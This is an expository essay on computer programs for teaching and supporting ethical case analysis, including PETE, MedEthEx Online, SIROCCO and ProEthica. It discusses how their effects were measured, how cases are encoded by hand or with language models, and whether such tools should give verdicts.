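*What Does Knowledge Have to do with Ethics?* raises a different difficulty. In much ethics teaching, the case already defines the problem, so students put little effort into defining it themselves. At work, somebody has to notice the problem first. Harry would open EthXpert only after he had started to worry about the lake. SoDIS has an advantage here, because a team can run it on every project, even when nobody is worried. Its long list of questions is tedious, but could lead the team to a problem they had no reason to suspect.

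## Teaching case analysis with software and measuring what students learn

Students on a professional ethics course are supposed to learn to notice and analyse moral problems, handle disagreement and justify a decision to other people. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, argued in an influential report on ethics teaching that a course should help students form and criticise their own convictions rather than make them accept the teacher's. Medical schools also want students to learn to communicate well. A panel of American physicians and ethicists that met in 1983, quoted by Fleetwood, Vaught and colleagues (2000) in *MedEthEx Online*, included "interactional abilities" among its goals. A doctor may know that a patient can refuse a treatment, yet explain this so badly that the patient never realises there is a choice.

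Checking whether students reach the teacher's answer to a case is easy, but it doesn't reliably measure what they have learned. Most case questions have only two or three possible answers, so a student can guess or work out what the teacher thinks. A student can also reach the teacher's answer through poor reasoning.

### The same answer from two students

*The Role of Professional Knowledge in Case-Based Reasoning in Practical Ethics* (Pinkus, Gloeckner and Fortunato, 2015) includes interviews with two students about the case of Christine, a bioengineer whose company makes parts for artificial hips. She has found a cheaper material that seems just as good, but nobody has done long-term tests on it. She wants to test it, but her manager wants to use it straight away without telling the customer.

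Both students noticed the missing tests and the secrecy, and neither would sign a document about the new material. The first student would refuse to use it, start the tests and, if necessary, accept being fired. The second was uncomfortable but thought the decision was up to management, and agreed when the interviewer asked whether he would just let it go. He said he would "probably" not sign, but that the company could probably find somebody else. The two students would get the same mark on a multiple-choice test that covered only the signature.

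The interviewer also asked for similar cases. The first student thought of implants that had gone on the market without proper testing and had worn out or had poisoned patients. The second thought of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after managers decided to launch it over engineers' objections. As Pinkus and colleagues point out, this should have made him reconsider deferring to the manager. A program could have retrieved the Challenger case for him, but he would still have had to see what it implied for Christine.

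The first student also knew more about materials, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from moral reasoning. In their main study, Pinkus and colleagues compared cases written and analysed by three groups: students with expert knowledge of a research area in bioengineering, novices in such an area, and students who wrote about a field that interested them but they did not know in depth. They conclude that knowledge of the field plays a significant role in learning moral reasoning, and connect this with the psychologist Micki Chi's finding that experts often succeed because of what they know about a subject, without having better general strategies. For example, children who know about dinosaurs or chess can remember as many items from those subjects as adults.

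If ethics works the same way, a program that teaches only a general procedure will leave out much of what students need. The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers sorted students by the knowledge they already had, and the experts may also have been more interested in their cases or better students.

*Using Student-Authored Case Studies to Teach Bioengineering Ethics* describes a required 14-week course in which Pinkus had students write a case based on their own research and then analyse it. The students have to find a problem for themselves, which a program with ready-made cases cannot make them do.

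### PETE

PETE, the Professional Ethics Tutoring Environment, came from the same university. Ilya Goldin, Kevin Ashley and Rosa Lynn Pinkus built it to help students prepare a case before they discussed it in class. It gives instructions for each step of an analysis and a form to fill in. To illustrate, Christine's case would go through the steps roughly as follows.

1. **Relevant facts, known and unknown.** The material is cheaper, and the customer doesn't know about the change. Nobody knows how long the material will last in a patient's body.
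2. **Conceptual issues.** The company promised material of the best quality. The student has to consider whether an untested material could count as that.
3. **Ethical issues, specific and general.** The specific issue is whether Christine should go along with the secrecy. A more general one is what engineers owe to patients they will never meet.
4. **Resolutions.** The student suggests several, examines their consequences and chooses one.

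The separate space for unknown facts is useful because nobody knows the most important fact in this case. A student who only summarised the story could easily overlook that gap.

Like Ethos, PETE leads students through a sequence of steps, but it also stores the answers of earlier students. After finishing a step, a student can compare her answer with theirs, though the program can't identify which of the stored answers are good. The second student in the interviews might have learned from the first that Christine could start the tests herself. He might equally have found ten people who deferred to the manager and concluded that this was normal.

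Reading an old answer is also a poor substitute for arguing with someone. Psychologists who studied moral discussions found that students' reasoning developed most when they extended or attacked each other's arguments. A student can attack a stored answer, but its author won't reply. This matters less if students use PETE to prepare for a class, where other people can respond to them.

Goldin, Ashley and Pinkus do not seem to have published results on what students learned from PETE. To measure this, they would have needed a way to tell better analyses from worse ones.

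### What experienced reasoners do differently

Researchers can learn what a better analysis looks like by comparing beginners with people who have had more practice. Ashley and Keefer gave the same 12 dilemmas to 14 pupils at a good suburban high school and six graduate students of medical ethics. All the dilemmas were about whether to disclose information, and nine involved health care. The participants wrote what the person in each case should do and why.

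In one case, Dr. Lewis has an elderly patient with high blood pressure who needs a rest from her demanding family. Medicare will pay for three days in hospital, but she needs longer. The question is whether he should report her condition as more serious than it is. One graduate student said no, because this would cheat everyone who pays for the system, and said social services should deal with the family. Another started from the doctor's obligation to provide adequate care. This student said Dr. Lewis should look for a free care fund, a nursing home, or a different but correct diagnosis that would allow a longer stay. If all of these failed, he should report the more serious condition and explain to the patient why.

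Ashley and Keefer classify the first answer as an appeal to a general principle and the second as reasoning from a role-specific obligation, a duty that comes with a person's job. They also found a third strategy, used mostly by the high school pupils, which was to appeal directly to consequences.

The graduate students reasoned from role-specific obligations in 68% of their 63 answers, and the pupils in 28% of their 149. Another 30% of the pupils' answers appealed to principles and 24% to consequences. Ashley and Keefer also divided the answers in each strategy into three levels. An answer at the lowest level needed only an action and a justification. To reach the highest level, the student also had to reject an alternative explicitly, or describe conditions under which a different action would be right and show that those conditions did not hold. Nearly 40% of the graduate students' answers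 reached the highest level of role-specific reasoning, compared with about 3% of the pupils'.

These results are preliminary. The 63 answers came from only six people, and Ashley and Keefer had not yet checked whether two coders would classify the answers the same way. The graduate students also knew more about medicine, and a pupil who has never heard of a free care fund can't suggest one. Ashley and Keefer think medical knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference, because medical students also seem to need teaching in ethics, but their experiment could not separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of skill in ethical reasoning.

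It is also unclear whether the more complex answer about Dr. Lewis is better. The second student considered the patient's situation much more carefully than the first, but concluded that a false report to Medicare was permissible. Many teachers would prefer the first student's conclusion and the second student's reasoning, and a single grade for both would not show that difference.

Hardly anyone compared cases, which was the most awkward finding for the builders of Truth-Teller. Ashley and Keefer had expected the more experienced group to reason like casuists, and had chosen dilemmas that invited comparison. Even the graduate students made few explicit references from one case to another. Ashley and Keefer suggest that comparing cases may still be a good way to learn, since it draws attention to the obligations of a role and the facts that make them apply, even if people stop doing it openly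 once they have learned. This is plausible, but they did not test it, which would require teaching one class by comparing cases and another without doing so.

### Scoring an analysis

Researchers at Pittsburgh and the Colorado School of Mines tried to score written analyses without relying on a correct answer. They assessed whether the student recognised the dilemma, used the relevant information, analysed the options, considered several people's perspectives and proposed a sensible resolution. They tried the scheme on 120 students, from freshmen to graduates, each of whom wrote about three dilemmas.

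"Recognised the dilemma" is still vague enough that two teachers could easily disagree about whether a student had done it. Goldin, Ashley and Pinkus broke it down into three questions about each important concept. Here are the questions, with safety in Christine's case as an invented example.

- **Did the student label the concept?** "This case is about safety."
- **Did the student define it?** "A product is safe if its risks are ones that an informed user would accept."
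- **Did the student apply it?** "A hip has to bear weight for many years, and nobody knows whether this material can."

Applying the concept matters most of the three and is the hardest to detect automatically. The first student in the interviews applied the concept of safety without using the word "safety" in any of the printed answers. A simple program can search for a label, so a tutoring program that gave credit for whatever it could detect would teach students to insert the names of concepts into their essays.

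To check a scoring scheme, researchers usually have two people score the same essays independently. The percentage of essays on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two graders each decide that 90 of 100 students applied the concept of safety, and they agree about 90 of the students. If they had handed out their 90 passes at random, they would still have agreed about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

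κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Pinkus and Gloeckner developed a scoring instrument for bioengineering students, and the Pittsburgh group later tested it. Independent coders agreed on how to apply it, and it was sensitive to gains in knowledge, so it can be used to compare students before and after a course. Agreement between coders doesn't establish that they are measuring good moral reasoning, though, since they would also agree on something unrelated to it, such as the number of words in each essay.

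### The trial of MedEthEx Online

The most thorough of these evaluations was of MedEthEx Online, which shares only its name with the Andersons' program. The user plays a doctor and types questions to an on-screen patient, who answers in text, audio and video from a database of prepared replies. The user can consult a lawyer, an ethicist and other experts before choosing what to do. The program then comments on the choice and lists the communication techniques the user applied or left out.

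Fleetwood and colleagues tested the program on 173 second-year students in a required bioethics course at a medical school in Philadelphia. The school had split them into two sections by taking alternate names from an alphabetical list. The 89 students in the first section had eight lectures and eight small-group discussions. The 84 in the second had the same lectures but only six discussions. For the other two topics, confidentiality and assisted suicide, they used the program for about 45 minutes each, working on the same patients that the first section discussed.

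Afterwards, every student met a standardized patient, an actor trained to play the same person for each of them. The actor played Susan Lakeside, a woman with HIV whose husband doesn't know she has it, and used an 11-item checklist to record whether the student had raised matters such as the risk to the husband, condom use and the state's law on telling partners.

| Measure | Eight discussions | Six discussions and the program | Statistically significant? |
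|---|---|---|---|
| Final exam | 83 | 83 | No |
| Ethical and legal content raised with the actor | 55% | 69% | Yes |
| Communication skills | 86% | 83% | No |
| Patient satisfaction | 87% | 79% | Yes |
| Feeling prepared for legal issues about confidentiality | 4.0 | 4.8 | Yes |

The program group also did better on the 14 exam questions about confidentiality, but not on the 15 about assisted suicide. The two groups felt equally prepared for ethical issues and for communicating with patients. The article's abstract reports that the program group rated the course slightly better, but its main text reports no significant difference.

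The equal exam scores mean little, because most of the exam covered topics that both groups had studied in the same way. The difference in content is more impressive, at fourteen percentage points, or about one and a half checklist items and roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation. The checklist mostly doesn't reward a particular verdict. If a student gave Susan time to tell her husband herself, the actor noted separately whether the student would eventually tell him if she didn't, so two students who disagreed about this could get the same score. But one item does give credit for saying that the husband needs to know.

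However, the program group had already met Susan on the screen. Fleetwood and colleagues use this to explain why the actors were less satisfied with that group, since the students had already asked their questions once and asked fewer the second time. But familiarity may also have raised the group's other score, because these students had practised the conversation and received comments on it, while the first section had only talked about Susan. The researchers could have tested whether the students had learned about confidentiality in general by using an actor with a different secret, such as a bus driver who hides his epilepsy from his employer. The exam results on confidentiality are weak evidence of wider learning, because the researchers made many comparisons and found no such difference on assisted suicide.

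The design leaves other questions open.

- **Whether either method taught anything.** Both groups had lectures and readings on the two topics, and no group had only those. Two equal scores could mean that the discussions and the program were equally useful or equally useless.
- **Whether the timing mattered.** The second section took the course from October to December, after the first had finished. Its students had been in medical school for longer, and its lecturers had just taught the same material. Fleetwood and colleagues say that this had not made a difference in earlier years.
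- **Whether the students would treat real patients better.** They knew that the meeting with the actor was part of the course. Fleetwood and colleagues themselves call the students' ratings of their own preparedness a dubious measure.

Students from the two sections could also talk to each other. One student in the first section came across an early version of the program while hacking, and the researchers dropped her data.

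Despite the good results, Fleetwood and colleagues intended to keep the discussions, in which students hear how classmates of other religions and backgrounds see a case. In the 1999–2000 academic year, they assigned the computer cases as homework and spent ten minutes of class time on them. The National Institutes of Health took a similar position in 2009, when, according to Pinkus and colleagues, its guidelines on research ethics training stopped accepting online modules alone and called for at least eight hours of case-based discussion.

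### Viewpoints without an answer: Dax Cowart

In 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and left Cowart blind and severely burned. He repeatedly asked to be allowed to die, but his doctors gave him months of extremely painful treatment against his will. He recovered, became a lawyer and still maintained that his doctors should have respected his refusal.

In the 1990s, Robert Cavalier, Preston Covey and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University turned the case into an interactive program, which McLaren describes in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*. The user watches interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor, his lawyer and his nurses, along with film of his burn treatment. From time to time, the program asks whether Cowart should be allowed to die. It then uses the answer to choose material that may make the user reconsider.

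The Carnegie Mellon program suits the Hastings Center's aims very well. Users who would let Cowart die have to listen to people who cared for him and thought he would come to value his life, while users who would continue the treatment have to watch it. The Andersons' MedEthEx would reduce the case to a few scores, one of which would depend on whether a man in such pain could refuse treatment with full autonomy. The Carnegie Mellon program lets users decide that question themselves, and gives them much more evidence than a written summary would.

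The program isn't neutral even though it withholds a verdict, because whoever edited the film decided how much to show of a man in agony and how much of a calm interview with a doctor, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. Challenging every answer is also a problem, because students who thought carefully and students who guessed both meet opposition, and both might conclude that every answer has an equally good reply.

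Success is hard to define here. A student who changes their mind hasn't necessarily learned anything, since the new view may be less well supported than the old one. A better test might ask students to state the best case against their own view before and after using the software, and have graders compare the two answers without knowing which came first. A student could do much better the second time without changing their view on whether Cowart should have died.

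### Newer platforms

PEaRCE, the Platform for Ethics and Responsible Computing Education, applies a similar idea to computer science undergraduates. Castro explains in *Development and Impact Assessment of an Interactive Online System for Computing Ethics* that students play a member of a technology project whose appealing product could harm people. They decide whether to talk to the people it might affect and to others involved in the project. At the end, they learn about the project's possible impacts and get feedback on their choices in these conversations.

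In pilot courses, most students chose to talk to stakeholders first. They found the platform easy to use and said that the conversations raised issues they had never thought about. These responses are encouraging for the design, but Castro reports no test of what students learned and no comparison with another way of teaching. Choosing to consult stakeholders in the simulation is also weak evidence of how students would behave at work. It takes one click, and students on an ethics exercise can probably guess that it is a good idea, while an employee may have to go over a manager's head to do it. Some students noticed this problem and raised concerns about power in the workplace.

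In *Argument Schemes for AI Ethics Education*, Green and Crotts wrote lists of considerations for particular fields and added them to a program that students of AI ethics can use to diagram their own arguments. The list for health care contains the four principles of medical ethics, privacy, and the absence of a hidden motive. Students note which considerations support an action and which oppose it, then write a justification explaining how the considerations together lead to a conclusion. The program doesn't supply this justification, so a student could use the rule that the Andersons' MedEthEx learned or argue against it.

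In one of Green and Crotts's examples, a robot called Halbot breaks into Carla's house and takes her insulin, because Hal will die without it. Saving Hal supports the theft, while the risk to Carla and the violation of her autonomy count against it. But the list defines harm and autonomy in terms of "the patient", and Halbot is treating Hal, so the patient is Hal. Green and Crotts reasonably include Carla anyway, but a student who followed the wording closely might leave her out. They planned to study later whether the lists improve students' arguments.

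Language models could remove one of the main difficulties that Fleetwood and colleagues faced in the 1990s, which was getting a program to understand typed questions. Occasional crashes mid-conversation also ruined the illusion of talking to a patient. A language model can play Susan Lakeside without a database of prepared replies, but it may make her frightened with one student and agreeable with the next. Fleetwood and colleagues counted it as an advantage that every student had a comparable experience. Without that consistency, teachers would find it harder to tell whether a student had handled her well or had met an easier patient. A trial could avoid this problem by using the model for practice and the same trained actor for the test, provided the actor plays someone the students have not met.

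## Turning written cases into data: by hand and with language models

A student who reads Susan Lakeside's story has to work out which facts matter. The reasoning programs in the earlier sections could not do this, so a person chose the facts for them before they compared, retrieved or weighed anything.

| Program | What people decided before it ran |
|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Each character's reasons, including Terry's chance to set the children an example |
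| SIROCCO | Which events make up the story and which action is in question |
| MoralDM | Which values are sacred, and how to express dilemmas that its language system couldn't translate |
| MedEthEx | How much harm and benefit is at stake and whether the refusal is fully autonomous |
| GenEth | Which features an action can have and to what degree it has them |
| Guarini's network | Which motives and consequences a case can mention |
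| METHAD | The answers to its 20 questions |

These decisions often determine the result. In MedEthEx, changing the autonomy score by one unit reverses the advice. They also take a lot of work, which was the more obvious problem for the early builders.

### What an encoding costs

The clearest early account of encoding cases by hand comes from law. GREBE, a program developed at the University of Texas, analysed workers' compensation claims using rules and precedents. *A Case-Based Approach to Problem Formulation* (Branting, 1992) reports that its test cases averaged 89 statements each, all typed in by hand. Entering a case typically took several orders of magnitude longer than running the program, and the result often needed a lot of debugging. GREBE's analyses of 18 invented claims compared well with those of law students, but the program was unusable in practice, which Branting attributes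 to the encoding rather than the reasoning.

He adds that people in the Texas group often represented identical facts differently. Two workers with the same injury could get different analyses because different people had typed in their claims.

Branting's solution was to build each new encoding from old ones. His example is Stanley, who leads a surveying crew, does some of his work at home, and is injured while driving to the construction site. The original encoding of Stanley's case had 51 statements and took hours to write. With the new tool, the user entered a few basic facts, and the program found similar stored cases and filled in the rest from them. The user then corrected whatever didn't fit. The new encoding took minutes and had 32 statements, nine of which the user typed.

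The new encoding is shorter because it omits facts that did not contribute to the match with the closest precedent, which was about an estate agent injured between his home and his office. This is a drawback if the employer's lawyer wants to argue that Stanley's case was different, because some of the facts she needs might be missing.

### Entering a case for SIROCCO

McLaren and Ashley knew about GREBE's difficulties when they designed SIROCCO's web tool. Their paper on the tool appeared in the conference volume *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (Althoff, Bergmann and Branting, 1999). To keep encodings consistent, they gave users a fixed vocabulary of 70 types of people and objects, 190 types of action, event or state, and 11 expressions for time. The website had a tutorial, definitions, 47 encoded cases as examples, and a program that checked the syntax of each new entry.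 Users who needed a missing term told the researchers, who could add it.

At least six people across the United States used the site to add 35 cases, but McLaren and Ashley describe the work as "by no means easy or quick". Users had to decide which facts were relevant, whether to add facts that the text only implied, when to split a sentence into several facts, and which of several similar terms to choose.

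The published encoding of Case 92-6 shows how much these choices matter. Technician A samples drums on a client's property and believes that they contain hazardous waste. If they do, the law requires a procedure that includes notifying the authorities. His supervisor, Engineer B, tells him only to document the samples. Engineer B says that because the client gives the firm other business, he will only tell the client where the drums are. He then tells the client that the drums contain "questionable material" and suggests removing them. The client hires another firm to remove them.

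The encoding has 14 facts. It omits Engineer B's reason for saying so little, which counts against him, and his suggestion to remove the drums, which counts in his favour. It records his message to the client as "provides limited information to", which is already close to a criticism.

Such choices also affect retrieval. SIROCCO's first stage, which counts shared types of fact, gives Case 89-7 a score of 10 as a match for Case 92-6, the fourth-highest score among 63 cases. In Case 89-7, the owner of an apartment building wanted the engineer's report kept secret. The published counts show three weaknesses in this score.

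- McLaren and Ashley say that a user could have left out the client's hiring of the second firm as irrelevant. Without this fact, the score would be 9.
- Four of the ten points come from the term "informs". In Case 92-6, Technician A informs Engineer B of his belief, and Engineer B does *not* inform the client. The program counts both as instances of the same term.
- Both encodings mention a danger to safety, but this adds nothing to the score. In Case 89-7, the danger is a separate fact. In Case 92-6, it is part of the statement that Technician A knows about it, and the program counts only the main verb, "knows".

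The danger is probably the most important thing the two cases share. If the user had entered it as a separate fact in Case 92-6, the score would have been 11, even though the story was the same.

### What the 1999 test measured

McLaren and Ashley tested this first stage on 64 cases and concluded that it was not overly sensitive to small variations in description. The test supports this conclusion only indirectly, because nobody reworded a case or had two people encode the same one.

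They used the Board's citations to determine which cases were relevant to each other. They measured how far two cases cited the same or similar code provisions, and how closely case citations linked them. A direct citation gave a link of 1, and a shared citation to a third case gave 0.5. They then combined the two measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

relevance = (2 × overlap in provisions + link between cases) / 3

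For each case, they listed up to ten of the most relevant other cases and counted how many were among SIROCCO's ten best matches. One version of the program required terms to match exactly. Three others used progressively broader categories, in which being employed by a firm and being hired by it could count as the same thing.

The exact version did at least as well as the others at every level of relevance, and much better than a random selection. If users had often chosen different terms for the same event, the broader categories should have helped, so this result is some evidence that the vocabulary kept users fairly consistent. But broader categories also create false matches, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

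Case 70-4 had only seven facts, and the two most important had no exact match in any other case. The version that required exact matches found none of the relevant cases, while a version that matched terms two levels up the hierarchy found all of them. Case 77-11 had 17 facts, and SIROCCO found none of the cases most relevant to it because the many minor facts outweighed the few important ones. The number of facts depends partly on how much detail the user includes, so adding detail could make retrieval worse.

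### ProEthica's nine components

Researchers had been trying to get programs to work from written cases directly, and Weber, Ashley and Brüninghaus (2006), in *Textual case-based reasoning*, surveyed their work. Rosina Weber later worked with Christopher Rauch at Drexel University on ProEthica, in which a language model writes the encoding. (ETS has an unrelated training course with the same name.)

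Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, lists invented content and inconsistent output among the weaknesses of language models. To limit both, ProEthica uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things an encoding can contain and how they are related. The model has to fit what it finds in a case to these definitions. It can propose a new class if nothing fits, but a person has to approve it. The ontology serves much the same purpose as SIROCCO's fixed vocabulary.

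In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) divide a case into nine components. A professional *role* brings general *principles*, which lead to specific *obligations*. *States* describe the situation, and *resources* are the knowledge available to the people in it. *Events* prompt people to take *actions*, while *capabilities* and *constraints* determine what they can and may do.

This is much more demanding than encoding a case for SIROCCO. SIROCCO's users described what happened and, for cases the Board had judged, recorded which provisions it had applied. ProEthica's model also has to identify what the engineer ought to have done, and on what principle.

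### Case 24-2 as data

Rauch and Weber demonstrate the program on Case 24-2, which NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) summarises. Client W hires Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's drafts has retired. Engineer A therefore enters the client's information into AI software to draft the report, and uses an unfamiliar AI tool for the design.

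Engineer A checks the report thoroughly but gives the design only a cursory review. The client finds that the design has misaligned dimensions and lacks safety features that local regulations require.

The Board found the use of AI for the report partly unethical, because Engineer A had shared the client's private information without permission and had left out necessary technical citations. Using AI for the design was not wrong in itself, but Engineer A had not supervised the work properly.

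ProEthica extracts the encoding in three passes, each of which builds on the results of the previous ones.

| Pass | Component | Number | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Context | Roles | 4 | Engineer, client |
| | States | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
| | Resources | 29 | NSPE Code II.1.a |
| 2. Norms | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| | Obligations | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
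| | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify beyond competence |
| | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| 3. Time | Events | 3 | Client requests AI design |
| | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

These numbers add up to 133, although Rauch and Weber give the total as 134. The third pass also found 12 temporal relations and six causal chains, one of which leads from the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation.

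A user reviews the results after each pass. In the published example, the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain.

The program then analysed the encoding and found two tensions between principles, such as efficiency against competence, and two conflicts between obligations, such as delivering on time against validating the work. It listed six actions that people took (one fewer than it had extracted) and five alternatives, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. It classified the case as a violation of the boundary of AI competence. Finally, it produced an interactive presentation with a timeline, profiles of four participants, the decision points, and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

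### Checking the encoding against the opinion

Several of the published examples do not fit the Board's opinion.

| In the encoding | In the opinion |
|---|---|
| The client requests an AI design | Engineer A chose to use AI and did not tell the client |
| The engineer lacks AI competence, which leads to a violation | Engineer A had never used the design tool but was "not incompetent"; the problem was poor oversight |
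| The engineer uses AI without verification | Engineer A checked the report thoroughly and the design superficially |
| Code provision II.1.a is a resource | The Board cites nine provisions, and II.1.a is not one of them |

Rauch and Weber may have shortened some labels to fit a short paper, and "lacks AI competence" could just mean that the tool was new to Engineer A. The first row is harder to explain this way, because it attributes the engineer's decision to the client. The fourth row is also odd, because II.1.a applies when someone overrules an engineer's judgment, and nobody overrules Engineer A.

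The ontology can't prevent such mistakes. "Client requests AI design" fits the definition of an event, even though it didn't happen. The user's review did not remove it either, and most of the user's changes concerned definitions and classes. In his dissertation, Rauch describes the review as governing the shared vocabulary, which is different from checking each statement against the story.

Some difficulties come from the opinion itself. The Board writes in its discussion that AI's role in the documents warranted disclosure under the provision on giving credit to others, but it concludes that there is no ethical obligation to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it. An encoder must decide whether to list disclosure among Engineer A's obligations, and either choice hides the Board's uncertainty.

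### Finding the precedents the Board cited

Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested retrieval on 119 of the Board's cases. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. ProEthica makes separate embeddings for each of the nine components, so a user can search, for example, for cases with similar principles but different actions, and see which items produced a match.

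The structured methods found the Board's cited precedents at three to eight times the random rate. They also outperformed a method that embedded whole sections of the opinions. McLaren had compared SIROCCO only with full-text search, so this is new evidence that structure still helps when the alternative is searching by meaning.

The share of the cited precedents that the program finds depends on how many cases it returns. Suppose it returns ten of the 118 other cases. A random list of ten would contain about 8% of the cited precedents on average, so three to eight times that rate would be about 25% to 68%. At the lower end, an engineer relying on the list would miss most of the cases that the Board considered relevant.

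How useful the result is for a new case also depends on which parts of each opinion the model encoded. The Board's discussion of Case 24-2 describes an earlier case, 98-3, in which an engineer bought a CD-ROM and began offering design services with no experience in the field. If the encoding of Case 24-2 draws on this discussion, it will resemble Case 98-3 partly because the Board has already compared the two. An engineer with a new problem has only the facts, with no such comparison to encode.

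A program can also find the right precedent for the wrong reason. The encoding of Case 24-2 emphasises lack of competence, which should make it similar to Case 98-3. The Board cited Case 98-3, so a match would count as a success in the test. But the Board explicitly distinguished the two cases on competence and cited the earlier one mainly because it warned against letting technology replace an engineer's judgment. A better test, which ProEthica's separate scores make possible, would check whether the components that produced each match are the ones the Board relied on.

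Rauch's dissertation also reports a user study in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of the program's five analytical views helpful for analysing a case. This suggests that the program presents cases well, but people can find a clear timeline helpful even if one of its events never happened. To measure whether reviewers notice mistakes, one could insert a few mistakes into correct encodings and count how many the reviewers find.

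### Using past decisions without an encoding

Language models can read cases directly, so a program might not need an encoding. Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this approach in *Case Law Grounding* on two tasks, predicting whether moderators had removed a comment from a Reddit community and predicting how toxic a group of people would find a post.

Chen and Zhang's program uses embeddings to retrieve the 15 past cases most similar to a new case. A person or a language model then marks which of these are precedents, and the most common decision among the precedents becomes the decision in the new case. Chen and Zhang compared this method with giving the person or model a list of written rules. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules.

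| Group | Decisions by people | Decisions by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: raters who had seen toxic posts | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity: raters who had also been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

The exception, r/AmItheAsshole, is the most interesting group for ethics because it is a forum for discussing who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. Chen and Zhang suggest that some of its comments are longer and more complex, so the search picks up superficial similarities, and even a relevant precedent may point to the wrong decision because of some other detail. The Board's opinions are longer and more complex still. However, when Chen and Zhang tested the language model on more cases, it did significantly better with precedents even for r/AmItheAsshole.

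The human participants also made their own decisions after seeing the past cases, without being held to the precedents they had selected. In r/AmItheAsshole, these decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on rules. In the other four groups, they were not significantly more accurate. This fits the idea that complicated cases are more useful to think about than to count as votes, although it is only one group, and the task was to predict what moderators did, not to judge who was in the wrong.

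The method also records less than ProEthica. Chen and Zhang ask only whether a past case is a precedent, not why, because writing out reasons would take too much work. A colleague who disagrees can see which precedents the person chose but has to guess which similarity mattered.

Moderation and professional ethics differ in a more basic way. A moderator judges the comment itself, so the text contains nearly everything at issue. Engineer A's case is a description of events, and its writer chose which facts to include, so skipping the formal encoding does not restore the facts left out.

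### Who decides what is relevant now

The work of translating a story into formal statements kept GREBE out of practical use. Language models remove most of that work. Users no longer have to learn 190 terms or spend hours typing, and builders can add cases without recruiting people to encode them.

Checking the result properly would bring back some of the work. At one minute per item, comparing the 134 items in Case 24-2 with the opinion would take a reviewer more than two hours. Few people will do this for every case, especially when most of the items look right.

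Errors are also harder to notice than when people encoded cases by hand. Someone encoding a case had to read it closely, and knew which facts she had left out and where no term quite fitted. A reviewer of ProEthica's output sees a long list of well-formed statements. She can catch a false statement if she remembers the case, but nothing in the list shows that a statement is missing, and a list of 134 items can look complete even when it isn't.

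Language models may have made encoding more consistent, since one model can encode every case under the same definitions, but this needs testing. Researchers could now easily run the test that was missing in 1999 by rewording the facts of a case, repeating the extraction and checking whether the program retrieves the same precedents. They could also compare the encodings of two different models, and a reviewer could check the disagreements first. Agreement would not prove that the encodings were right, since both models might make the same mistake, such as recording Engineer A's choice as a client's request.

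What counts as relevant is still decided before the cases are compared. That decision now depends partly on the people who chose the nine components, partly on the model, and partly on whoever wrote the text. The writer will matter more if ProEthica starts to accept users' own stories, as Rauch and Weber plan. If an engineer in Engineer A's position doesn't mention that she entered the client's private information into the software, ProEthica may never look for precedents on confidentiality unless it prompts her to say what she entered.

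## Choosing what to give the user: materials, arguments or a verdict

Suppose a patient refuses an operation he will die without, and his wife wants the doctor to operate anyway. A program designed like SIROCCO would give the doctor similar cases and the rules that an ethics board applied to them. One designed like Truth-Teller would give arguments for operating and for accepting the refusal. MedEthEx would advise the doctor to stop trying to change the patient's mind, provided the doctor had entered his refusal as fully autonomous. METHAD would give a number between 0 and 1, with anything below 0.5 meaning that the doctor should not operate.

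How much work a doctor has left depends on what the program gives her. If it gives her past cases, she has to decide which of them matter, and if it gives her arguments, she has to weigh them. With a verdict, she only has to decide whether to believe it, and she can easily skip that step when she is tired.

### What the builders wanted

McLaren held that programs should supply material and leave the decision to people. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, he explains that people start from very different moral premises, which are often tied to religion and which nobody fully understands. A program that gives a verdict has to adopt some of these premises, but a Catholic engineer and an atheist one can both find it useful when a program retrieves Case 89-7, even if they disagree about the Board's decision.

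McLaren and Ashley describe ethics as a field in which people must justify their decisions but cannot prove them correct. This supports showing the user arguments on both sides. The doctor will have to defend her decision to the patient's wife, and she will do it better if she already knows the best objection to it.

Anderson and Anderson, writing about machines that act by themselves, think a verdict is appropriate where ethicists agree. Designers usually keep such machines safe by blocking particular kinds of bad behaviour in advance, which the Andersons consider ad hoc and often too restrictive. They argue that a principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree would leave the machine more options.

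The argument for giving a verdict is simpler when the program is an adviser. If every ethicist would give a doctor the same answer, there is little point in making her work it out from six precedents during a night shift. But she may not be able to tell whether they would all agree, because their agreement depends on how the case is described, and she has to describe it herself.

METHAD's builders proposed an advisory score, so that the user can recognise a borderline case.

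### The debate over METHAD

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the article on METHAD in July 2022 with a set of commentaries. The project page by Meier, Hein and colleagues, *METHAD*, repeats the main intended uses. The program could help train medical students and future ethicists, and give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases that are not important or controversial enough for an ethics committee.

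The second use is riskier because a patient's daughter who consults the program at home has nobody to tell her if she misunderstood a question, whereas a committee can discuss a strange score and overrule it.

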